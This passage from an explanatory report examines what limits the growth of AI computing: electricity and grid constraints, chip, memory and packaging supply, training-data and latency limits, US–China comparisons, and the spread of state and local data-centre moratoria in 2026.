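Waiting for electricity can cost a developer more than building a power plant. One gigawatt can run about 590,000 H100s, which would cost $17.6 billion. If the chips sat unused for a year while the owner waited for a power connection, the owner would lose about $4 billion in repayments and returns, using the six-year life and 10 per cent return from the earlier break-even example. A gas plant of the same size costs $0.9 billion without carbon capture. The owner could therefore pay several times the usual price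 for a plant that was ready a year sooner and still save money.

Epoch AI thought in 2024 that developers could arrange a rapid expansion of gas or solar power three to five years after deciding to. It warned that going beyond about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort, and it conservatively assumed that nobody would try. By December 2025 it was more confident, arguing in its newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up, because he expects operators who can pay for chips to find a way to pay for power. But he also calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, which would reach the threshold in Epoch AI's 2024 warning. By comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

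Building at that speed has some precedent. The United States added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010, so 100 GW would take four years at the same rate. The new plants would also need more wells and pipelines, and NextEra's chief executive has named pipelines as a possible obstacle.

The usual reply is that a higher price doesn't necessarily produce more equipment. Suppose a factory makes 100 turbines a year and has orders for 300. A data-centre developer can pay a utility for its place in the queue, but this shortens the developer's wait by lengthening the utility's. Output rises only if the manufacturer opens another production line, which it will do only if it expects the orders to last. It may doubt that they will if its customers are borrowing heavily to build ahead of their revenue.

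Much of the gas power planned for American data centres may never be built. By August 2026, developers had proposed about 180 GW of new gas plants in the United States linked to data centres, nearly as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. But satellite images show that many of the on-site projects are still at an early stage, and the IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to supply data centres worldwide by 2030. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 180 GW includes plants that would feed the grid.

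CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing, but it assumes this and doesn't try to prove it. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* says America has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centres. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* says the country is technically capable of building the gas plants and pipelines, and that the main obstacles are institutions and regulation. If that is right, money alone won't remove these obstacles, but a government could.

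Data centres could also use the grid when others don't need it. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25 per cent, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW. A Duke University study described by the Council on Foreign Relations puts the figure at roughly 100 GW, without new plants or lines.

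That would be a good deal for developers. A cut of 0.25 per cent equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The $100 billion of data centres in the earlier example, which must earn $24 billion a year, would lose about $60 million in revenue. Ostrovsky says developers aren't already doing this because it is technically difficult, since training needs steady power. CSIS adds that no framework rewards large customers for cutting their demand when power is scarce. Having 76 GW to spare across the country also may not help a town much if its only power line is at capacity.

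### Higher bills and weaker grids

A new data centre can make its neighbours' electricity cheaper or more expensive. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 TWh, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover grid costs. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and the existing grid can carry it, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend $400 million more a year on new lines and transformers, and spreads the cost over all customers, the charge rises to 11.7 cents.

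Up to 2025, the first effect seems to have been at least as strong. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found growth in demand was associated with lower average prices across American states. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price increases than the country as a whole.

In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year before. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. Texas has also attracted many data centres, but it relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose much less.

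Utilities also risk building for customers who don't stay. A gas plant or transmission line takes decades to pay for. If a data centre closes when its first set of chips wears out, the utility's other customers must cover the remaining cost unless the utility made the developer guarantee payment.

Reliability is a separate worry. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. In 2025 it couldn't buy enough of these commitments to meet its target, according to Works in Progress. Axios' *Future of Energy* describes a projection in which new gas plants do the most to narrow PJM's gap, but a sizable shortfall remains through the end of the decade. A shortfall makes the operator more likely to have to cut off some customers on the hottest or coldest days, and a governor who has to choose between homes and a data centre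 will readily choose homes. Developers who want power at all hours therefore have to worry about whether the grid can also supply its other customers, even if they can outbid them.

### Forecasts that were too high

Amory Lovins, a co-founder of the energy research organisation RMI, and Michael Liebreich, who founded the firm that became BloombergNEF, warn that past forecasts of computers' electricity use were far too high, and that utilities may be about to build for demand that never comes.

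The best-known failed forecast appeared in a 1999 *Forbes* article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, who thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within ten years. More than 25 years later, data centres use 5 per cent. Including home computers and phones would raise the share, but to nowhere near half. Mills now runs the National Center for Energy Analytics, which expects data centres to require a large expansion of gas.

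Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold while their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent, largely because of efficiency gains, according to a 2020 study in *Science* by Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues. Companies were replacing their own wasteful server rooms with large, well-run data centres, a saving they can make only once. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet say that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour.

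Forecasters can also count the same data centre more than once. A developer may apply to several utilities but build in only one place, and each utility counts it as a new customer. In northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, the planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can supply at their peak, and the IEA says that not all of them will be built. Some forecasters also have a stake in the forecast. Anthropic said in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028, in a report that asked the government for faster permits.

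However, data centres are now using more electricity. According to the IEA, their use rose from about 270 TWh in 2020 to 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 12 per cent a year, with growth of 17 per cent in 2025 alone. The IEA has also tracked 93 purpose-built AI sites by satellite. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. A half-finished building is much better evidence of demand than an application to a utility, though a site can still lose its tenant before the last phase is built.

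Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. Earlier in 2026, the IEA expected data centres to use 945 TWh in 2030, including 465 TWh at AI-focused sites. Its November outlook puts the total at about 1,000 TWh. If American AI data centres reached the 100 GW on Ostrovsky's trend line and averaged 60 per cent of capacity, they would use 526 TWh, more than the IEA's earlier forecast for AI sites worldwide. Our World in Data notes that some critics consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters. The IEA also reduces its forecast to allow for equipment shortages, so a low forecast doesn't necessarily mean that customers want less.

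Even data centres' current electricity use is uncertain. S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is 788 TWh, about 60 per cent above the IEA's. Cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P includes, probably accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference.

### The United States and China

China has much less trouble supplying electricity. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". China added 355 GW of generating capacity in 2023, compared with 29 GW in the United States, according to figures from the think tank Ember cited by the technology writer Azeem Azhar. In 2024 it connected 429 GW, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal.

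Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds. Average output is lower than capacity, partly because solar panels produce nothing at night. If China's new plants ran at a fifth of their maximum on average, they would supply about 87 GW. That is well above the 53 GW that all the world's AI-focused data centres would draw on average in 2030, according to the IEA's earlier forecast.

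China can also build plants that take longer to construct, such as nuclear plants, faster than the United States can. Its nuclear projects often take seven years or less from approval to operation, while the most recent American reactors took more than a decade. The IEA expects coal to supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres in 2030, and gas to supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for American data centres.

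China has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced chips, and it has much less computing power than the United States. Among the AI supercomputers surveyed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China had 15 per cent, according to a summary quoted by Human Progress. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

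The comparison between China and the United States supports the claim that a country can build enough electricity supply if its government wants it and it has the industrial capacity. It also makes engineering limits a less likely explanation for the American delays, since the physics of transmission lines and reactors is the same in both countries. It gives less support to the idea that profit from AI drives the construction, because China was adding hundreds of gigawatts a year to supply its whole economy, and AI data centres are only one of the customers.

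### The limit set by sunlight and heat

Shulman's long-run forecast involves far more energy than any of these plans. He told 80,000 Hours that sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2×10¹⁷ watts. People use energy of all kinds at an average rate of about 2×10¹³ watts, based on Our World in Data's figures. Capturing 5 per cent of the sunlight would provide 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times present use.

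He expects waste heat to be the hardest limit to avoid. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so for a small addition of heat

ΔT ≈ (T / 4) × (ΔP / P)

where T is the temperature at which the Earth radiates, about 255 degrees above absolute zero, P is the sunlight it absorbs, about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts, and ΔP is the added heat. Present energy use warms the planet directly by about 0.01°C, which is tiny next to the effect of greenhouse gases. Adding 10¹⁶ watts from nuclear fusion, for example, would warm it by about 5°C, before counting any knock-on effects such as melting ice. Solar panels would add less, because the ground beneath them would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

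The 30 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025 would have to double about 18 times to use 10¹⁶ watts. At one doubling a year, roughly the recent pace, that would take until about 2044. But after only seven doublings, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates, so the pace could continue only if power plants multiplied far faster than they ever have. Shulman thinks robots could build them. He expects the chips to move into space once waste heat becomes a problem on Earth. He estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as Earth does.

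## Chip and memory supply

Developers could run short of chips long before they run short of solar energy. Many companies can build a power station, but only one makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few others dominate the later steps of production. If these companies are slow to expand, even a very rich customer has few other suppliers. This concentration also makes it easier for governments to control supply, and the United States already takes advantage of it to restrict exports.

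### Four steps and their suppliers

Nvidia and other firms design AI chips. To print them on thin discs of silicon called wafers, manufacturers need lithography machines, which draw the circuits with light. As 80,000 Hours explains, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that can print the most powerful AI chips. Cuofano (2026) reports in *Is The AI Bubble Popping?* that ASML plans to expand its capacity by roughly 30 per cent in each of the next two years.

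TSMC, the world's largest chip manufacturer, uses these machines in factories called fabs, which take years to build and are mostly in Taiwan. In 2024, it could still make many more AI chips. Epoch AI calculated that the two million H100s expected that year would take only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity for chips of that generation. Nvidia could get more by outbidding phone makers such as Apple, which had taken about 90 per cent of the newest generation in 2023. Supply is now tightening, and analysts cited by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 in *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* expect TSMC to fall 15 to 20 per cent short of demand in 2027.

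An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The South Korean company SK Hynix has about 57 per cent of the market, according to the Tom's Hardware article *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. Its main rivals are Samsung and Micron. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, says it takes at least four to five years to secure more wafers. Samsung expects to open its next memory plant by 2028, and Micron doesn't expect its planned HBM plant in Japan to start production before 2028.

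The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 86 per cent of high-end AI chips in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

Packaging capacity is the quickest to add, but equipment makers now need at least seven to nine months to deliver the tools, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). Customers also have some alternatives, such as Intel's rival process, which could handle the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. Nobody offers a similar alternative to ASML's most advanced machines.

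Every AI chip goes through all these steps, so extra capacity at one is useless without enough at the others. If TSMC doubled its packaging lines but HBM output rose by only 30 per cent, TSMC could finish at most 30 per cent more chips of the same design.

### Epoch AI's estimate and the output of 2026

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that a single training run in 2030 could use 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, with 100 million as the central case. It assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, in line with growth in packaging and HBM, and that each new chip would be 44 per cent faster than the previous year's. As in its estimate for power, it assumed that the largest run could use about 26 per cent of the total.

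Epoch AI expected developers to run out of power first, but thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has added 100 GW before. In chipmaking, AI already used most of the advanced packaging, so little was left to take from other customers, and a new fab needs a lot of capital and highly specialised workers. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC increased its capital expenditure by 15 per cent a year, but its wafer capacity grew by only 8 per cent a year. Epoch AI estimated that even if spending grew by 50 per cent a year, capacity would grow by only 27 per cent.

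So far, packaging capacity has grown at about the fastest rate Epoch AI considered. The table starts from the about 14,500 wafers a month that TSMC could package in December 2023 and compares Epoch AI's range with later estimates. Those estimates come from analysts and press reports, and they vary.

| End of year | Growth of 30 per cent a year | Growth of 100 per cent a year | Reported or forecast wafers a month |
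|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32,000 | 116,000 | 106,000 to 130,000 |
| 2027 | 41,000 | 232,000 | 180,000 to 227,000 |
| 2028 | 54,000 | 464,000 | 220,000 to 260,000 |

The central case now looks cautious. For one run to use 100 million H100-equivalents, the world would need about 385 million in total. It had about 20 million at the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them bought that year. If nobody retired any chips, yearly purchases of H100-equivalents would have to grow 1.6-fold each year to bring the total to 385 million by the end of 2030. With chips getting 44 per cent faster each year, the number of chips bought would have to grow by only about 13 per cent a year. To reach the top of Epoch AI's range, it would have to grow by about 60 per cent a year, faster than packaging is forecast to grow in 2028.

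DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, together they would have more computing power than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

### Why chipmakers expand cautiously

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that TSMC and ASML generally expand much more slowly than they could because the investments are very risky. In 2023, TSMC got 6 per cent of its revenue from AI chips and expected the share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman thought both companies were underestimating demand. He said TSMC was also wary of a general decline in chip sales, which would leave it with idle factories and newly trained workers it would have to fire.

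Chipmakers have good reason to worry about building too much capacity. Portfolio Adviser's *Has AI broken the semiconductor cycle?* describes how past surges in demand each set off a wave of factory building, followed by oversupply, collapsing memory prices and years of poor returns. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, similarly says that firms that misjudge the cycle are left with expensive, idle plants.

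Shulman was right that TSMC would underestimate demand. By July 2026, the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Cuofano reports that it has since committed another $100 billion to Arizona and announced 13 new fabs in Taiwan.

Shulman thinks that if demand were certain, buyers could pay enough to make much faster expansion worthwhile. In 2022, TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion, and its property and equipment were worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. If the price of a $30,000 chip rose by the same factor, the chip would cost $2.77 an hour over three years instead of $1.14. That would still be cheap if one chip could replace a $100-an-hour professional.

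Shulman also expects AI to ease the shortage of skilled workers by telling less experienced people how to build and run a fab. But AI that can do this doesn't exist yet, so it can't help build the fabs that make the chips needed to train it.

### Demand that doubles while a factory takes three years

Suppose a manufacturer can make 100 chips a year and sells them for $1,000 each. At that price, demand doubles every year, but a new factory takes three years to build. The manufacturer orders one today that is large enough to meet demand growing by 50 per cent a year, the rate TSMC once forecast for AI servers. Before the factory opens, the price rises until customers want only 100 chips a year. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of demand, which the table sets at 1 and then at 2.

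| Year | Chips wanted at $1,000 | Chips made | Price if elasticity is 1 | Price if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | $2,000 | $1,410 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 | 800 | 338 | $2,370 | $1,540 |

In the second year, the price has quadrupled in one case and doubled in the other, but no extra chips have been made. The manufacturer may respond to high prices by ordering another factory, but it won't open until the fifth year. In the meantime, the chips go to the buyers who can pay the higher price. Someone replacing a lawyer can pay $4,000, while someone whose project is worth $1,500 has to drop it or wait.

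If the manufacturer had foreseen the doubling, it could have ordered capacity for 800 chips and brought the price back to $1,000 in the third year. But suppose demand had stopped growing after the first year, at 200 chips. With an elasticity of 1, the price in the third year would be $250 with the larger factory and $590 with the smaller one, so even a cautious manufacturer would lose heavily. TechInsights' *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* argues that real downturns happen this way. It finds little correlation between excessive spending and later slumps, and attributes the slumps to the long delay between spending and output and to unexpected swings in demand.

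The manufacturer also has less reason to build than the high prices suggest. With an elasticity of 1, its customers spend $800,000 in the third year whether it makes 338 chips or 800, so a monopolist would profit more from the smaller factory. Normally a rival could build more and take the sales, but that threat is weaker in an industry with one supplier of lithography machines and three big makers of memory.

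### The memory shortage

SK Hynix is in roughly the second year of this example. CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the memory industry's worst year ever for supply. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030. Kwak has an interest in this forecast because it supports the company's prices and share price, and he made it in an interview on the day SK Hynix began trading on the Nasdaq. But the company's profits show that the present shortage is real. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that it earned 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026.

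SK Hynix has an operating margin of 80 per cent and can afford to build more capacity. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of one quarter's operating profit. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off gain on another investment. This fits Shulman's account of a company that holds back on expansion even when business is extremely good.

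But SK Hynix may be unable to expand much faster at any price. Kwak says there is no sign of oversupply and expects any future downturn to be gradual, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). If he believes that, fear of a crash shouldn't limit expansion much, and the four to five years it takes to get more wafers would explain most of the delay.

Investors are less confident than Kwak. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because they feared that spending on AI would slow. Customers have taken on some of the risk by signing long-term agreements for more than half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028, but contracts that end in 2028 do not protect a plant that opens in 2030.

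High prices have led memory makers to switch production from the ordinary DRAM in phones and computers to HBM, the memory used in AI chips, which increases supply much faster than building new plants could. Epoch AI expected HBM output to double or triple between 2023 and 2024, mostly through such switching. Buyers of phones and computers now pay more as a result. In February 2026, the research firm Gartner forecast that the combined price of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise by 130 per cent by the end of the year. It expected computer prices to rise by 17 per cent, computer shipments to fall by 10.4 per cent and phone shipments to fall by 8.4 per cent. It also expected cheap models to be affected most and consumers to keep their computers 20 per cent longer.

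Economic pull increases HBM supply most quickly when memory makers switch existing production to it. Once they have switched all they can, making more HBM requires new plants, which take a long time to build.

TSMC has raised its prices much less than the memory makers have. It is reportedly considering increases of 5 to 10 per cent for advanced wafers in 2027 and up to 20 per cent for packaging. If its supply is 15 to 20 per cent short of demand, increases this small may not discourage enough buyers, and TSMC will have to choose whose orders to fill. Customers who want more than their original allocation may pay up to 25 per cent extra. A new developer without an allocation might be willing to pay far more and still have to wait.

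TSMC has the same problem with its own suppliers. It normally uses its size to negotiate equipment discounts, but this year it reportedly accepted the existing prices, apparently because getting the tools on time mattered more.

### Training data and communication delays

Epoch AI also studied two limits that more chip factories wouldn't directly remove, one of which is training data. In 2024, the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web had around 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. Researchers usually find it best to scale a model's size in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data would go with a model 30 times as large and take 900 times the compute. That would allow a run of about 8×10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the 2×10²⁹ that Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030.

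Images, video and audio could add much more data, though Epoch AI wasn't sure how much they would help a model reason. With these included, its estimate of the largest possible training run ranged from 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP, the widest range for any limit it studied.

Developers can pay publishers for access to their archives, but the supply of existing text is limited, so they can also have AI generate training data. For example, a model might write a thousand solutions to a programming problem, and the developer could test them all and train the next model on the ones that work. Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating a training set with careful reasoning would take about as much compute as training on it, so relieving the data shortage this way would roughly double the demand for chips. Generated data works best in subjects such as maths and programming, where answers are easy to check,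 and models that learn too much from their own output may get worse. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the data limit fairly smoothly by training AI on its own interactions with simulations and the real world.

The other limit is delay. Training has to finish one batch of data before starting the next. Each batch passes through the network's layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results along the way. If a batch takes at least a tenth of a second and the run needs 100 million batches, training takes at least about 116 days, however many chips the developer buys. Larger batches reduce the number needed, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch adds little to what the model learns.

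Epoch AI estimated that these delays would limit runs to between 3×10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, well above its central estimates of the limits set by power and chips. To go further, developers would have to fund research into better network designs, faster communication software or new training methods, and wait for it to succeed. In the meantime, they could use additional chips to train several models at once or to serve customers.

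## Opposition to data centres and the movement of projects

A developer that has found chips and electricity still needs permission to build. Shulman accepts that rich countries often refuse it. He told 80,000 Hours that in cities such as New York and San Francisco, legal limits on building have pushed the price of housing to several times its construction cost. But he doesn't expect similar limits to hold back AI, because he thinks some places will welcome the construction and become regulatory havens.

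### How a haven is supposed to work

A very profitable project can bring a local government revenue that is huge compared with its budget, so Shulman expects some governments to try hard to attract one. In his example, the United States refuses to allow construction, while the United Arab Emirates permits it and multiplies its income a hundredfold. The United States would then come under pressure to relax its rules.

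A place with permissive laws can take in data centre projects opposed elsewhere only if it also has land and available electricity. The projects also have to be able to move, which gets harder once a developer has bought a site and spent years in the queue for a grid connection. Residents of the new location have to benefit enough to keep supporting the officials who let the developer in.

So far the gains are modest. Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, cites an estimate by the Virginia legislature's research commission that they add 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. The $9.1 billion is about $1,000 for each of Virginia's nearly nine million residents, which is worth having but won't make people in other states feel poor. Shulman's hundredfold gain would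 come only after AI could do most human work, and developers need their permits before then.

### The pauses of 2026

In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on new data centres above 20 MW, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The pause would have made Maine the first state to halt large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill after legislators declined to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centres.

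New York became the first US state to impose a statewide data centre moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for one year for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. By May, data centres totalling nearly 12 GW had asked to connect to the state's grid, with more than 8 GW of that joining the queue in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. A few weeks before Hochul's order, the legislature had passed a stricter bill with a pause starting at 20 MW. In early December, a law with stringent rules was on its way to Hochul for her signature, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

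The pause in Texas matters more, because developers plan to build far more there. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until officials completed an audit, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September. Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

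The regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November at Abbott's request, but the pause on grid approvals continued into December, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Hinojosa plans a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for residents. She doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A majority of the Republican-controlled state senate has sponsored a bill that, from September 2027, would set rules on cooling, water, the grid and tax breaks.

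Opinion among politicians has shifted quickly. When four New Mexico Democrats proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By September, Deb Haaland had added one to her platform, and she has since won the governorship and promised to order a pause on her first day, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. They hold 158.6 GW of planned data centres, 41 per cent of the national total, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). More than half of that capacity is in Texas.

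Cities and counties started passing moratoria earlier. By August, most states had at least one local moratorium, usually a pause to give officials time to write rules (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In one New York town, more than 350 residents came to a board meeting to oppose a 300 MW data centre, and the board unanimously approved a moratorium (Rockefeller Institute, *Updates on the Cloud*). Seattle, Spokane and many other cities and counties in Washington State have moratoria, but the state doesn't. A leading legislator there calls a moratorium "a short-term solution" and prefers permanent rules (Ford, 2026, *Is the honeymoon over for data centers in Washington?*).

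Voters have backed these restrictions almost everywhere they have had the chance. The election reference site Ballotpedia counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026, across 13 states. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 of them, 46 in favour of tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). In Monterey Park, California, 88 per cent voted for a permanent ban (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*). But measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these results can't show how the average town would vote. The races for governor cover whole states, but voters had many other reasons to choose a candidate.

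### Moratoria in court

Local governments usually choose temporary pauses over permanent bans, partly for legal reasons. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because it excludes a lawful use of land. If that is right, Monterey Park's ban is vulnerable to a legal challenge. Courts have decided few cases on temporary pauses, and the early decisions conflict.

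In Missouri, a developer's companies won an injunction against Benton County's data centre moratorium in October, but a judge denied them one against Springfield's in November because they hadn't shown irreparable harm (KSMU, 2026, *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*). A California court ruled against Imperial County's emergency moratorium because the county had too little evidence of an immediate threat to the public (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

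Developers have a better case if they spent money before the rules changed. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a company had spent $11 million on plans for a 750 MW site when the county adopted a one-year moratorium. A judge exempted the company, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed another developer's suit, partly because the developer was inconsistent about which property right it claimed, but left it free to sue again (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

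A lawsuit can be enough to make a county withdraw a moratorium. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium in May by three votes to two. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court, claiming that the moratorium had made those rights worthless, and the county replaced it with a new approval process. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) interprets the repeal as a sign that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. State legislatures have much wider powers than counties, so this argument wouldn't apply to a statewide law.

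### Do refusals stop projects or move them?

New York had few data centres to begin with. Getlen gives figures from the market research firm Cleanview, which tracks large sites, for July 2026:

| State | Operating | Planned | Planned as a multiple of operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 17.4 GW at 371 sites | 36.4 GW in 438 projects | 2 |
| Texas | 7.0 GW at 129 sites | 98.6 GW in 241 projects | 14 |
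| New York | 0.2 GW at 9 sites | 9.8 GW in 25 projects | 48 |

If New York cancelled every project in the table, the capacity planned nationwide would fall by only about 2.5 per cent. Developers also announce far more capacity than they build. Rystad Energy counts 300 GW announced for 2027 to 2030 and expects 121 GW to open. If New York turned away 10 GW, developers could replace it by completing a few more of the projects already announced in other states. This shift would be hard to detect because no individual project would have to move.

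Brent Gilfedder, a lawyer at King & Spalding, told Getlen that developers would go to other states. He also thought some might plan 49 MW sites to stay under New York's limit. This was a prediction made within days of Hochul's order, but it is plausible for developers who hadn't yet committed to a site.

Forecasts don't settle where data centres will go. Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026) describes a report by Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment. Bloom expects Texas to have nearly 30 per cent of American capacity by 2028, while California and Iowa lose share because of scarce power, complicated permits and slow grid connections. But in a forecast quoted by S&P Global (2026), data centres' demand for power grows even faster in Iowa than in Texas in 2026. Bloom also made its forecast in January, when Texas still seemed welcoming to data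 centres.

Construction data offer a better test. Cleanview checks satellite images every month and records when a building's foundation and steel appear. Its *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports that construction starts fell from 11.7 GW in the second quarter to 8.4 GW in the third. Developers then started 4.6 GW in October alone, the second-highest monthly total on record.

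| Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | Satellite images of construction sites | Starts down 28 per cent in the third quarter, then a strong October |
| Thomas | Adds up planned capacity in states whose governors back a pause | 158.6 GW exposed to a pause |
| Rystad Energy | Forecast that allows for the risk that projects fail or run late | About 3 GW delayed if a new Texas pause lasts until September 2027 |

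The summer slowdown probably had little to do with the pauses. Developers get their permits well before they pour foundations, so a pause that began in July or August would mostly affect later quarters. October's new buildings included 450 MW in Abilene, Texas, and 461 MW at a Michigan campus that local residents had protested, according to Rives and Dlin (2026).

Thomas's total is about fifty times Rystad Energy's because he counts everything a pause might affect, including projects that nobody will ever build. Rystad Energy estimates that about half the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction, and that only 16 per cent of the planned capacity it expects to open still needs approval. It also expects slow construction to make nearly a third of the capacity due in those years late, a much larger delay than the pauses would cause.

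Rystad Energy forecasts that if the pauses lasted another year, the country would have 170 GW of capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a reduction of 4 per cent. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030, so most of the affected projects would be delayed rather than cancelled or moved.

None of these counts follows cancelled projects to see whether their developers built elsewhere instead, so they can't show how many moved.

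Ireland and Singapore have refused data centres for longer. In the early 2020s, Ireland's grid operator largely stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin. Sites that already had contracts kept growing, and data centres' share of the country's electricity rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2023. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019, and developers soon began building across the Malaysian border in Johor, which had hardly any before. Johor had the land and power that Singapore lacked and was close enough to serve the same customers. This shift fits Shulman's mechanism much better than any American case does, although Johor has since turned down some projects because of their demands for water and power.

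### Local costs and distant profits

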